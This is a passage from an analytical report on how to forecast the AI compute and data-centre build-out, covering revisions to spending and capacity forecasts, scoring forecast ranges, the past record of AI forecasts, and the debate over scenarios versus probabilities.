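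Borrowing had already become expensive. *SemiAnalysis创始人深度解析*, 李's Chinese report on an October conference, put the yield on unsecured bonds from CoreWeave and similar companies at close to 15%. These "neoclouds" mainly rent out AI chips and often depend on borrowed money. If one of them borrowed the full $38 billion for a data centre with 1 GW of computing equipment, it would owe $5.7 billion a year in interest at 15%, compared with $3 billion at 8%. Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, said at the conference that builders other than the largest cloud companies account for nearly half of the demand for construction. They struggle to get financing unless a large cloud company promises to buy the capacity.

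On 13 November, SemiAnalysis cut its 11-day-old forecast of worldwide 2030 spending on AI accelerators (chips such as Nvidia's) from $1.53 trillion to $923 billion. EconoTimes' *SemiAnalysis Cuts 2030 AI Accelerator Spending Forecast to $923 Billion* (2026) says the main reasons were that leading AI developers had added recurring revenue more slowly in the third quarter and that financing had become scarcer. Delays to 5.8 GW of US data centres mattered less. 456X Semi-AI's *SemiAnalysis Slashes AI Accelerator Outlook* (2026) also ranks the midterm elections below revenue and financing.

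SemiAnalysis cut its forecast for compute by much less than its forecast for spending. It lowered its forecast of total spending for 2027 to 2030 by $1.6 trillion, or about a third. But it lowered its forecast of chip shipments for 2026 to 2030 by only 17%, according to 钛媒体's *机构：将2028年全球AI加速器资本支出预期由1.04万亿美元下调至7580亿美元*. 456X Semi-AI attributes most of the difference to falling prices, including cheaper memory and lower profit margins at Nvidia. As the commenter on Nesov's post had described, chips get cheaper when spending slows, so compute falls by less than spending.

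SemiAnalysis cut its forecast again in December. 金融界's *SemiAnalysis大幅下调2028年AI算力需求预测* (2026) reports that its figure for 2028 fell from $758 billion to $590 billion, below its forecast for 2027. The firm estimated that AI developers added $35 billion of annualised recurring revenue in the second quarter and $33 billion in the third, and expected them to add $20 billion to $25 billion in the fourth. It lowered its forecast of OpenAI-related demand by 6 GW, left Anthropic's unchanged, and said that a much stronger OpenAI model could reverse the outlook. Within weeks, the 2028 forecast had come to depend partly on the quality of one company's next product.

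The research firm Gartner (2026) calculated that data centre owners would need $8.5 trillion of revenue through 2030 to cover announced capital spending, financing costs and a 12% return. It expects them to earn at most $3.6 trillion, according to Cooter (2026) in *AI datacenter capex will far exceed forecast revenue through 2030*. Hong's (2026) headline, *The AI boom is nearly $5 trillion short of paying for itself*, leaves out Gartner's condition that companies keep spending at their current pace, which they probably won't do if the gap is real.

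The gap also depends on the cut-off date. Gibson (2026), in *$3,5trn of AI infrastructure spend risks being exposed to impairment*, gives Gartner's spending forecast as nearly $1 trillion in 2026 and another $6 trillion from 2027. Because the required revenue exceeds the full $7 trillion, Gartner seems to expect even equipment bought in 2030 to pay for itself by the end of that year. If companies spread the $6 trillion evenly over four years and wrote off each purchase over five years, they would have written off only about $3.3 trillion by the end of 2030. Revenue of $3.6 trillion would leave little for running costs, interest and profit, but the shortfall would be far smaller than $5 trillion.

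Meanwhile, companies that rent out compute could hardly meet demand. *Smaller AI Spending Forecasts, Sold-Out Computing Power* (Thoelcke, 2026) quotes CoreWeave's chief executive as saying the company was "largely sold out through 2027". CoreWeave had a backlog of about $132.5 billion, and prices for its older chips had risen 30% to 50% in a quarter. Oracle was using 97.9% of its AI chips and renewing expired contracts at prices 20% higher.

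These reports are compatible with the lower forecasts because they cover different years. Sold-out capacity is strong evidence about demand in 2026 and fairly good evidence about 2027. SemiAnalysis cut its forecasts most for 2028 and later. Backlogs extend further, but a contract for 2029 is only as reliable as the customer's ability to pay that year, which for many of these contracts depends on a few AI developers raising more money.

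### Forecasting capabilities from a compute path

A conditional forecast can handle this dependence by assuming one path for compute. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) does this for time horizon, a measure from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. A model's time horizon is the length of the software tasks it can complete with a given success rate, measured by how long the tasks take a skilled person. Time horizons at a 50% success rate doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

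Whitfill and colleagues assume that the time horizon depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. They also assume that algorithms improve through experiments, that compute limits those experiments more than researchers do, and that developers divide compute between training and experiments in fixed proportions. Since compute and the time horizon have both grown at roughly constant rates, the model implies that the two rates are proportional:

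$$\text{future horizon growth} = \frac{\text{past horizon growth}}{\text{past compute growth}} \times \text{future compute growth}$$

If compute growth fell from 5× a year to about 2.2×, its logarithmic rate would halve, and the time horizon would double every 14 months instead of every seven.

To project compute, the researchers used OpenAI's projections of its spending up to 2030, as reported in the press, and assumed that compute would keep getting cheaper at the past rate. On this path, compute grows at about its historical rate until around 2028, then more slowly. AI systems reach a time horizon of one month at 50% reliability in 2033, rather than in 2029 as they would if the old trend continued. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them happens after the slowdown. If the doubling time for the time horizon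 rises from seven months to 14, a milestone six doublings away arrives three and a half years late, and one 12 doublings away arrives seven years late.

As a check, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Time horizon rose with training compute at a similar rate in both families and across several benchmarks. After allowing for differences between the families and benchmarks, a single slope explained 91% of the remaining variation. The gains levelled off somewhat for the largest models, and the researchers did not consider the evidence decisive.

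The predicted delay is still untested because the slow and fast paths barely differ before 2028. In early 2026, Sarma and colleagues noted signs that the time horizon was growing faster than before. OpenAI's compute had also grown unusually fast in 2025, which fits the proportional relationship. But better training methods could explain the faster progress equally well.

The assumed compute path has changed more than the evidence on how much compute helps. SemiAnalysis' December cut suggests that OpenAI may have less compute in 2028 than it had planned. A user can enter a lower path in the researchers' web tool and get new dates without rebuilding the model. This is an advantage over a single forecast of when AI will reach a milestone, which would not separate changes in compute from changes in how much compute helps.

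The model has two serious weaknesses. It excludes the possibility that AI systems will speed up research on algorithms without needing much more compute, so it can't be used to argue against that possibility. It also treats compute as a cause of progress but ignores the effect of progress on compute. Better AI models bring in revenue, which pays for more compute, as SemiAnalysis recognised when it said that a stronger model could restore OpenAI's prospects. If progress is faster than expected, the slow compute path therefore becomes less likely.

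### How predictability falls with the horizon

The November revision roughly shows how quickly confidence should fall. The earlier figures for 2027 and 2029 in this table are calculated from the percentage cuts.

| Year | Accelerator spending, before | After | Cut | Cut to Nvidia's computing revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | About $774 billion | $627 billion | 19% | 22% |
| 2028 | $1.04 trillion | $758 billion | 28% | 39% |
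| 2029 | About $1.35 trillion | $796 billion | 41% | 56% |
| 2030 | $1.53 trillion | $923 billion | 40% | 66% |

SemiAnalysis left its spending estimate for 2026 almost unchanged, and its forecasts of data centre capacity for that year had been similarly stable. The revisions for later years come from a single firm during an unsettled month, and they show how much it changed its estimates rather than how accurate those estimates were. But a forecaster who had published a range of plus or minus 20% around the old 2030 figure would still have had to abandon that range in less than two weeks.

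The pattern also departs from the model behind Farmer and Lafond's error formula. In that model, a shock permanently shifts the level but not the growth rate, so it would have cut the forecast for every later year by the same percentage. SemiAnalysis's percentage cuts instead grew for each year up to 2029, as they would if it had lowered its estimate of the growth rate. When investors can revise their view of growth, errors widen faster than the formula predicts.

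The decisions that matter also change with the forecast horizon. For the next year, most of the money is spent and the buildings are going up, so the main risks are late equipment, slow grid connections and permits. These can delay a single site by many months, but the delays partly average out across the world. Two or three years ahead, companies have chosen many of the sites and ordered some of the chips, but lenders can still refuse to fund them. According to 李, Patel expects nearly 50 GW of data centres to be under construction worldwide in 2027. Those projects will largely determine what can open in 2028 and 2029, so forecasts for those years should become much more reliable once the projects' financing is settled. Most of the capacity for the early 2030s has no lender or customer yet, so forecasting it mainly means forecasting AI revenue and the cost of borrowing.

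## How accurate have past forecasts been?

SemiAnalysis's autumn cuts show how quickly forecasters can change their minds, but comparing forecasts with outcomes is a better test. The record so far is short. Forecasters have usually underestimated near-term totals such as revenue and capacity, and have usually expected individual data centres to open earlier than they did. Most forecasters published single numbers, so the record is more useful for measuring bias than for judging whether ranges were the right width.

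### Scoring a range

The simplest check on a set of forecast ranges is coverage, the share of ranges that contained the outcome. If 80% intervals are well calibrated, about 80% of them should contain it.

Coverage is informative only over many forecasts. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who gives ten independent 80% intervals has a 12% chance of getting six or fewer right. An overconfident forecaster whose 80% intervals contain the outcome only half the time has a 17% chance of getting seven or more right. Forecasters can also game coverage. Someone who knows nothing about the questions could achieve 80% coverage by giving absurdly wide ranges for four out of five and a very narrow range for the fifth.

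The interval score fixes the second problem by charging for width as well as for misses. For a range from $l$ to $u$ and an outcome $x$, it is

$$S = (u - l) + \frac{2}{\alpha}\max(0,\ l - x) + \frac{2}{\alpha}\max(0,\ x - u)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the probability that the forecaster assigns to outcomes outside the range, which is 0.2 for an 80% interval. Each unit by which the outcome misses the range therefore adds 10 points to the score. Lower scores are better.

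Take the combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, which reached $30.4 billion at the end of 2025. This is annualised revenue, meaning what the companies would earn in a year at their current rate. Suppose four forecasters had given these 80% intervals (all invented) a year earlier:

| 80% interval ($ billion) | Width | Penalty for missing | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 to 24 | 14 | 64 | 78 |
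| 8 to 40 | 32 | 0 | 32 |
| 20 to 35 | 15 | 0 | 15 |
| 1 to 100 | 99 | 0 | 99 |

The outcome fell 6.4 outside the range of 10 to 24, which adds a 64-point penalty to the range's width. The range of 8 to 40 scored much better despite being more than twice as wide. The range of 1 to 100 contained the outcome but scored worst because it was so wide.

With a penalty of 10, forecasters do best by reporting the range they believe. Raising the top of the range by $1 billion always adds 1 to the score for the extra width, but subtracts 10 if revenue ends up above the new top. Forecasters should therefore keep raising the top until they think revenue has only a 10% chance of exceeding it. The same reasoning applies to the bottom.

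Scoring the logarithms makes more sense for quantities that grow exponentially. In dollars, a $6.4 billion miss adds the same penalty whether the top of the range was $24 billion or $240 billion, although the second miss is trivial. In natural logarithms, the range of $10 billion to $24 billion scores 3.2 and the range of $8 billion to $40 billion scores 1.6, so the order stays the same but the gap narrows slightly.

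A single outcome is also weak evidence about who forecasts better. If revenue had reached only $20 billion, the range of $10 billion to $24 billion would have scored 14 and the range of $8 billion to $40 billion would have scored 32, where lower is better.

Few forecasts of the AI build-out include a range that can be scored. Metaculus, a website that combines predictions from many users, offers one in *What will the most expensive AI training run be*. For the one year that has resolved, the middle 50% of the crowd's forecast ran from $60 million to $214 million, with a median of $128 million. The answer was $178 million, inside the range but 39% above the median. A 50% interval should contain the outcome half the time, so one success is very weak evidence of calibration.

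### OpenAI's trend and CSET's slowdown

In 2018, OpenAI researchers reported that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled about every 3.4 months since 2012, which is more than tenfold a year. Many readers extrapolated this trend, although the researchers were describing past growth.

The 2018 trend soon stopped holding. If it had continued, compute would have grown more than 100 million times between late 2012 and mid-2020. According to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, one of the largest models of 2020 used about 600,000 times as much compute as a landmark model of 2012. Someone who extended the trend for just two years would have overestimated compute by a factor of a few hundred.

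In 2022, CSET argued that such growth could not last, and that a slowdown might already have begun, because training was expensive, AI chips were scarce, and very large models caused data congestion between processors. CSET considered it "almost certain" that developers could not overcome all three problems well enough to keep up the previous decade's growth.

CSET was roughly right about the rate of compute growth. Its 600,000-fold increase works out at more than 5× a year, and compute grew a little over 4× a year from GPT-3 in 2020 to Grok 4 in 2025, or about 1,700 times in total. CSET was much less accurate about what developers would do. It expected them to turn partly away from using more compute and towards better algorithms and specialised applications, and it advised policymakers to emphasise researchers' skills over computing power. Developers did improve their algorithms, but they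 also spent far more on compute. A reader who took "slowdown" to mean that training runs would stay near GPT-3's size would have underestimated the largest runs by a factor of about 1,700 within five years.

CSET's executive summary gives neither a growth rate nor a date for the slowdown, so both its supporters and its critics can claim to be right. If it had predicted growth of 3× to 6× a year, its forecast would now look excellent.

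Forecasts of training costs erred in the other direction. In 2022, the median forecast among superforecasters (people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests) was that developers would spend $35 million on the largest training run by the end of 2024. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* compares this with an earlier prediction of $1 billion by 2025 from Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher.

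With Denain and Wu's ranges for chip prices and utilisation, Gemini Ultra would have cost about $60 million to $280 million in 2023, so the superforecasters, despite their strong general record, had underestimated this fast-growing quantity a year before their deadline. Grok 4 would have cost about $600 million to $2.8 billion in 2025, which makes Cotra's figure look reasonable. These conversions are rough, since Google trained Gemini on its own chips, but the superforecasters' median is below even the lowest estimate.

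### Revenue and compute in 2025

The AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, asked 421 people to forecast AI developments in 2025. Their median forecast for the three companies' revenue was $16 billion, just over half of the actual $30.4 billion.

Half of these forecasters expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030, according to Epoch AI, so they were not sceptical about AI. Most had some experience in AI, though usually five years or less. In the same survey, they predicted the results of several technical tests well. For example, they predicted a top score of 40% on a set of very hard mathematics problems, and the best model got 40.7%.

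Some of the revenue error came from an outdated starting point. The survey gave participants a revenue total of $4.7 billion, but the OpenAI part of that total dated from August 2024. By the end of that year, the true total was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied 3.4× growth from $4.7 billion. The same growth from $6.4 billion would have given about $22 billion, so the starting point accounts for nearly half of the error on a logarithmic scale.

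Epoch AI puts more weight on participants' low growth estimates than on their outdated starting figure. Many participants who explained their answers expected revenue to double or triple, but it grew about 4.8×. Tripling from the correct starting figure would have given only $19.2 billion. Some participants may also have confused annualised revenue with revenue for the whole year, although only two of the 33 written explanations clearly show this. The explanations are too few and too vague to establish how much each mistake mattered, but a more recent starting figure would have helped.

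The scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, came much closer on a narrower question. It predicted that OpenAI's annualised revenue would reach $18 billion by the end of the year, and the actual figure was about $20 billion, according to AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). This forecast had a shorter horizon and used more recent data, so its accuracy is weak evidence of a better method. *AI 2027* was less accurate about OpenAI's valuation, which it predicted would reach $500 billion in June. The valuation reached that level in October.

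The AI Futures Project graded its own predictions by pace, where 100% means that events moved as fast as in its scenario. Its overall grade for quantitative progress was about 65%, averaged across categories. Averaging across individual predictions gives 75%, partly because seven of the 15 concerned compute, where growth was mostly on pace. The compute predictions are therefore more useful than the overall grade for judging forecasts of the build-out.

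The possible exception was the largest training run. The AI Futures Project thought that no leading company had done a substantially larger run than the one for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, but it said its uncertainty was extremely wide. The next test comes in March 2027, when a run of 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP ends in Dean's supporting forecast. That is 40 times the estimate for Grok 4, whereas growth of 5× a year from Grok 4 would give only about 7 × 10²⁷ FLOP by then.

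Even a prediction about the number of chips is hard to grade, because estimates of the actual number change. Dean's forecast of 18 million H100-equivalents for the end of 2025 looked slightly high against Epoch AI's first count of more than 15 million, but slightly low against its later estimate of about 20 million.

### More capacity than expected, later than promised

BloombergNEF also underestimated US data centre capacity in 2025. According to Utility Dive, installed capacity was more than 47 GW at the end of the year, 16% above the firm's forecast, which must have been about 40.5 GW. Almost every region exceeded its forecast, and Texas had the largest error, with 8.9 GW against a forecast of 7.4 GW.

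The higher starting point accounts for only part of the 52% increase in the firm's 2030 forecast the following July. Raising the old forecast of about 78 GW by 16% would have given 90 GW, so the remaining 28 GW of the new forecast came from faster expected growth, about 20% a year instead of 14%.

Forecasts for individual sites erred in the opposite direction. In November 2025, Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* listed five US sites that would probably reach 1 GW of total facility power, including cooling and other overheads, in 2026, and gave a month for each. Epoch AI has since updated its entries for *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle*, *Colossus 2*, *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta*, *Meta Prometheus* and *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, which give the power of the computing equipment at each stage of construction. According to its *Methodology*, Epoch AI multiplies this figure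 by 1.2 or 1.4, depending on the operator, to get total power, unless it has better evidence for a site.

| Site | Forecast date for 1 GW | Later estimate | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle | January 2026 | 23 March 2026 | 2 months |
| Colossus 2 | February 2026 | Between 6 April and 15 June 2026 | 2 to 4 months |
| Fairwater Atlanta | March 2026, "borderline" | At most 0.9 GW, with no further growth projected | Not on course to reach 1 GW |
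| Prometheus | May 2026 | 0.8 to 0.95 GW at the end of November; 1 GW between January and July 2027 | 8 to 14 months |
| Abilene | July 2026 | About 1 November 2026 | 4 months |

None of the five reached 1 GW in the forecast month, but for different reasons. At Prometheus, Meta finished many of the tents that house its chips before the gas plants that would power them were running. At Fairwater Atlanta, the forecast was wrong about size, and Epoch AI had warned that the site was borderline.

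The later dates are estimates too. Epoch AI gets high-resolution satellite images only occasionally, so it often has to infer when a building started operating from how long similar ones took. It dated the last two buildings at Abilene this way because Oracle had not said when they would be ready. Epoch AI also thinks only 80% of its estimates of computing power capacity, in megawatts, are within a factor of 1.4 of the truth, so Prometheus could be above or below 1 GW.

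Epoch AI has already made one revision larger than that. It once estimated that Prometheus had 680,000 H100-equivalents in May 2026, but its current entry lists 419,000. Anyone who scored a forecast against the earlier number would have to rescore it.

A forecast can miss a date and still be close on the year's total. Epoch AI was wrong about February for Colossus 2, but in November 2025 it also expected the site to become the most powerful AI data centre of 2026, with 1.4 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI now ranks it first, with about 1.5 million.

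National totals can exceed forecasts even when known sites run late, because forecasters miss other sites altogether, as SynMax found in its backtest. Epoch AI's database is much more selective than a national project list and covers an estimated 46% of the world's AI compute, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%. A forecaster who concluded from the five sites that AI construction runs late, and therefore cut a national forecast, could have made that forecast less accurate.

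### An expert forecast for 2030

For longer horizons, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) may provide the best forecasts to watch, because its organisers ask precise questions that they can score later. In late 2025 they surveyed AI scientists, economists, industry leaders, superforecasters and members of the public. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert expected the world to have 92 GW of hyperscale data centres by the end of 2030, while superforecasters expected 86 GW and the public 83 GW.

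BloombergNEF expects 118 GW in the United States alone, but its forecast isn't directly comparable with that of these experts. LEAP counts only hyperscale sites, which it defines as having 100 MW of capacity, whereas BloombergNEF counts all data centres. The two forecasts would conflict only if more than 78% of BloombergNEF's US capacity were at hyperscale sites, or somewhat less once hyperscale sites in other countries are included. That share could plausibly be high by 2030, since developers are building ever larger sites, so the forecasts may really disagree, but the headline figures aren't enough to tell by how much.

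The experts' median also falls within the IEA's projection of 62 to 108 GW. This agreement is only weak confirmation, because LEAP took its definition and its 2024 baseline of 36 GW from the IEA, and panellists may have anchored on the agency's numbers. Reaching 92 GW from that baseline would require growth of about 17% a year.

LEAP also asked about capacity in 2026 and 2027, so the first of these forecasts will resolve soon. In the same survey, the median expert predicted that the best score on a hard programming test would be 14% in 2026. A new OpenAI model reached 33% shortly after the survey closed. That suggests the panel may underestimate fast change, but a programming test is poor evidence of how well it forecasts construction.

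### Why the record is smaller than it looks

| Forecast | When made | Predicted | Outcome | Direction of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's trend, extended to 2020 | 2018 | Over 100-million-fold growth from 2012 | About 600,000-fold | Far too high |
| CSET's slowdown | 2022 | Growth below the previous decade's rate | Slower, but still about 4× a year | Right on the rate; overestimated the shift away from compute |
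| Superforecasters, costliest training run by the end of 2024 | 2022 | $35 million | At least about $60 million | Too low |
| AI Digest survey, revenue of three developers | About a year ahead | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | Too low |
| *AI 2027*, OpenAI's revenue | April 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion | Slightly too low |
| Dean, world stock of AI chips | April 2025 | 18 million | 15 million to 20 million | Unclear |
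| BloombergNEF, US capacity at the end of 2025 | By December 2025 | About 40.5 GW | Over 47 GW | Too low |
| Epoch AI, five sites reaching 1 GW | November 2025 | January to July 2026 | Three reached it late; two had not by the end of November | Too early |
| LEAP, world hyperscale capacity in 2030 | Late 2025 | 92 GW | Not yet known | Not yet known |

Four of these forecasts of money or capacity were too low, as was the Metaculus median. If each were independent and equally likely to be high or low, all five would be too low only 3% of the time, but they are far from independent. The AI Digest survey and *AI 2027* both missed the same jump in OpenAI's revenue, and the company's expected revenue helped finance the data centres that BloombergNEF undercounted.

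A standard approximation shows how much this matters. If $n$ forecast errors have a correlation of $\rho$ with each other, they carry about as much information on average bias as this many independent ones:

$$n_{\text{effective}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

If five errors have a correlation of 0.7 (an illustrative figure), they are worth about 1.3 independent errors. The record is in effect a single observation, that AI grew faster than forecasters expected during a boom. It provides no evidence of how the same forecasters would do in a bust.

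Correcting for the bias by adding 16% to every new capacity forecast, because BloombergNEF was 16% too low, would assume that the boom will keep exceeding forecasts. That may not hold, since SemiAnalysis was revising its long-range spending forecasts sharply downwards in autumn 2026. A more defensible response is to widen the range, especially upwards for the next year or so, where the evidence of underestimation is strongest.

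The five site dates are slightly better evidence because the sites have different owners and locations, and ERCOT found similar delays in Texas for projects due in earlier years. But one organisation produced all five dates using one method, and some of the delays may share a cause, such as scarce power equipment.

There is hardly any record for longer horizons. Sarma and colleagues write that forecasting of artificial general intelligence "lacks resolved forecasts for calibration", and forecasts of compute for the 2030s have the same problem. The tournament that produced the superforecasters' $35 million forecast had 172 questions on various risks and technologies. When Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reviewed the results, only 38 questions had known answers, all of them short-term. Farmer and Lafond's thousands of backtests partly fill the gap,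 but they use data from other technologies.

### What revisions reveal

While they wait for outcomes, forecasters can learn something from how much their own forecasts change. The error in today's forecast of 2030 equals the sum of all the revisions between now and the final count. If each revision reflects only new information, nobody can predict its direction, and the variances simply add up:

$$\text{variance of the error} = \sum_i \text{variance of revision } i$$

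Large past revisions suggest large future errors. BloombergNEF has published enough forecasts to estimate errors this way. E&E News' *Data center boom may need 36% more power than previously thought* covers the firm's December 2025 increase to its 2035 forecast, and the National Association of Manufacturers' *U.S. Data Centers May Need Even More Power* adds that the 2030 figure rose 21%. In this table, the 2030 figures from before July 2026 are calculated from the percentage changes.

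| BloombergNEF outlook | US capacity in 2030 | US capacity in 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | About 64 GW | 78 GW |
| December 2025 | About 78 GW | 106 GW |
| July 2026 | 118 GW | 194 GW |

The two revisions for 2030 were 0.19 and 0.42 in natural logarithms, with a root mean square of 0.33. If there were only one more revision of that typical size, an 80% range around 118 GW would run from about 78 to 179 GW. The same calculation for 2035 gives about 105 to 358 GW.

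BloombergNEF would publish about seven more revisions before the end of 2030 at its recent pace. Seven independent revisions of the same size would widen the range to roughly 39 to 355 GW. That is too wide, because the lower end is implausible when US data centres already had 47 GW in 2025, and because revisions should shrink as developers run out of time to add new projects before 2030. The single-revision range is closer to a minimum, since more than one revision is likely.

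Both of BloombergNEF's revisions were upwards, which could mean it reacts too slowly to evidence for a higher forecast. If so, readers should expect another increase. But two revisions are a tiny sample. If upward and downward revisions were equally likely, two independent revisions would both be upwards a quarter of the time.

A stable forecast does not justify a narrow range, because a forecaster who is slow to change their mind will make small revisions and large errors. Large revisions can also mislead if the forecaster has changed a definition or added a category of data centre. If the definitions and categories stayed the same, a range narrower than the last revision needs a good explanation. SemiAnalysis's November cut to its 2030 spending forecast was 0.51 on the same logarithmic scale, larger than either of BloombergNEF's revisions for that year.

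## Should forecasters give scenarios, probabilities or both?

Many forecasters publish several scenarios instead of one range. Scenarios can show why the build-out might speed up or slow down, for example because lenders pull back or chips become more efficient. However, most come without probabilities, so readers have to guess how likely each one is.

### Three meanings of "scenario"

Some scenarios, such as the IEA's for data centres, are model runs under stated assumptions. The scenarios in the IEA's 2025 report *Energy and AI* differ mainly in how fast people adopt AI, how quickly efficiency improves and how badly energy bottlenecks slow construction. Data centres use about 700 TWh in 2035 in the lowest case, 1,200 TWh in the base case and 1,700 TWh in the highest. Each figure is a forecast conditional on its scenario's assumptions. According to the *Special Report on Emissions Scenarios*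 from the IPCC, the United Nations' climate science panel, other researchers can reproduce scenarios like these if the documentation is complete. They can then check that the results follow from the assumptions, but not that the assumptions will hold.

Other scenarios are plausible extremes, which planners use to check whether a plan would still work if things went badly. BloombergNEF's chip-based estimate of 207 GW of new US capacity can serve this purpose because the firm presented it as an upper bound. An extreme is supposed to be unlikely, so it isn't a bad forecast just because it doesn't happen.

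A scenario can also be a detailed story. *AI 2027* describes, month by month, how growing compute and automated research might lead to superintelligence and an arms race between the United States and China. A story like this can show connections that a chart of gigawatts leaves out, such as a government stepping in because AI has become useful in cyberwarfare. But such a detailed story is almost certain to get some details wrong.

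A publication can combine narratives with numbers. The IPCC attached sets of model runs to narrative storylines, and *AI 2027* came with Dean's numerical compute forecast. Readers may then consider the story as credible as the numbers, or reject the numbers because they find the story far-fetched.

### Why the spread between scenarios is not an interval

*Large-Scale Data Center Integration in Power Systems* (Xie, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compares projections of US data centre electricity use from several major organisations. The projections for 2030 differ by several hundred terawatt-hours. Xie and colleagues write that this spread illustrates forecast uncertainty but is not a statistical confidence interval.

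The range of projections is not a prediction interval, because the projections are not a random sample of possible futures. Each organisation chose its own assumptions about AI adoption, efficiency and grid connections, and its own meaning of "high" and "low". The organisations also share data and can make the same mistakes. If they all count the same duplicate requests for power, for example, the whole set of projections will be too high, however wide their range.

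Xie and colleagues then write that the spread implies a larger standard deviation for forecasts three or more years ahead than planners usually face with industrial customers. This goes further than their own caveat allows. The claim may well be true, but it follows from the spread only if the projections behave like random draws.

The spread also changes when forecasters revise their views. McKinsey, a consulting firm, published forecasts of US data centre capacity in March, September and December 2024, and the forecasts rose each time. A reader who took the March figures as the limits of what could happen would have had to move those limits twice within a year.

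Scenarios from a single organisation, such as Epoch AI's three for the number of large models, have the same problem. The range between the lowest and highest scenarios could contain 50% or 95% of the probability, depending on how likely the forecaster thinks each scenario is. Adding a fourth scenario above the others would widen the range without making high growth any more likely.

### The dispute over climate scenarios

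Climate researchers argued about whether to attach probabilities to scenarios 25 years ago. For its 2000 report, the IPCC used six computer models to produce 40 scenarios of greenhouse gas emissions in the twenty-first century. It gave none of them a probability and wrote that there was "no single most likely" scenario. It also warned readers not to treat the distribution of scenarios as a measure of likelihood.

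In May 2001, the climate scientist Stephen Schneider objected in a *Nature* article, *What is 'dangerous' climate change?*, arguing that combating global warming requires an assessment of how likely it is. The IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) summarises the argument he and others made that if experts don't assign probabilities, decision-makers will assign their own, without the techniques experts use to control well-known biases.

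Grubler and Nakicenovic, who had worked on energy scenarios, replied that July in *Identifying dangers in an uncertain climate* (2001). They argued that researchers should study all potential outcomes and not try to guess the most likely one. In their view, emissions depend on human choices, which have no meaningful frequencies. Scientists can measure how often a river floods, but they can't rerun the twenty-first century to measure how often governments choose a given energy policy.

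Schneider's prediction about users came true the same month, when climate modellers published warming projections in the journal Science that treated 35 of the IPCC's scenarios as equally likely. The modellers needed some weight for each scenario. Equal weighting is a strong assumption, though it may look neutral. *Not all carbon dioxide emission scenarios are equally likely* (Ho, Budescu and colleagues, 2019) later found that experts did not consider such scenarios equally likely.

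Grubler and Nakicenovic's argument about frequencies is weaker for the AI build-out than for emissions in 2100. Some parts of the build-out repeat often enough to measure, such as construction delays and the share of requested power that finished sites use. Forecasts for the next few years will also resolve soon enough to show whether forecasters' subjective probabilities are calibrated. The argument applies much better to the early 2030s, when the amount built will depend on lenders and governments that may face choices with no close precedent.

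Investors have another reason to want probabilities. EDHEC Climate Institute's *How to Assign Probabilities to Climate Scenarios* (2025) points out that the price of an asset depends on the cash flows investors expect, and they cannot calculate these from scenarios that have no probabilities attached. A lender deciding what interest to charge on a data centre loan faces the same problem.

### Planning without agreed probabilities

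Other researchers tried to reduce the need for probabilities. In *Characterizing Climate-Change Uncertainties for Decision-Makers* (2004), Lempert, Nakicenovic and colleagues described "deep uncertainty", in which people don't know, or can't agree on, the right model, the probabilities of its inputs or the values to use in judging outcomes. They feared that in such cases people would believe whichever expert probabilities suited their existing views.

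They suggested starting from the available policies instead. An analyst runs each policy through many possible futures, finds the ones where it performs badly, and looks for cheap ways to protect against them. The analyst considers probabilities at the end, working out how likely the bad futures would have to be to justify a different policy.

A grid planner can use this approach. A common North American standard allows a shortage of power on one day in ten years, or 0.1 days a year. Planners usually test a power system against it by averaging expected shortages over many simulated futures:

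$$\text{expected shortage} = \sum_i p_i d_i$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability of future $i$ and $d_i$ is the number of shortage days a year in that future. Suppose a planned system would have 0.01 shortage days a year if data centres grow slowly, 0.05 if they grow moderately and 0.5 if they grow fast (all invented figures). With probabilities of 30%, 60% and 10%, the average is 0.083 days and the system meets the standard. Moving 10 percentage points from moderate to fast growth raises the average to 0.128 days, and the system fails.

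The planner therefore can't apply the standard without probabilities, but doesn't need exact ones. If the probability of slow growth stays at 30%, the system fails the standard once the probability of fast growth exceeds about 14%. Experts who disagree about whether fast growth has a 25% or 40% probability can still agree that the region needs more power plants or more flexible customers. If their estimates range from 5% to 30%, the disagreement affects the decision, and the planner knows to investigate how likely fast growth is.

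Lempert and colleagues acknowledged that this method is also subjective, because analysts choose which models, futures and policies to consider. They thought ordinary probabilistic forecasts were probably more useful where science can define the problem well, or where there are few ways to hedge. Next year's data centre capacity fits that description better than capacity in 2035.

### Detail, fan charts and scenarios

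In *Improving the way we think about projecting future energy use and emissions of carbon dioxide*, Morgan and Keith (2008) concluded that detailed scenarios tend to make people overconfident, which is the opposite of what scenario planners usually intend. Adding detail to a scenario makes it seem more likely to most people, although each extra detail can only lower its probability. If a scenario has ten steps and each has an 80% chance given the steps before it, the whole scenario has an 11% chance. Readers who concentrate on one vivid path also find it harder to imagine other ways of reaching the same outcome.

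The Bank of England long presented its inflation forecasts in fan charts, which gave probabilities but little explanation. Each chart showed a central path for inflation surrounded by shaded bands with stated probabilities. In 2024, Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, reviewed the Bank's forecasting and advised it to drop the charts. He found that they had weak conceptual foundations, added little to what the Bank could say more directly, and attracted little public attention. He recommended that the Bank publish alternative scenarios with its central forecast, to help people understand its policy choices and the risks it was weighing. In May 2025, the Bank published two scenarios, one with weaker demand and one with more persistent inflation.

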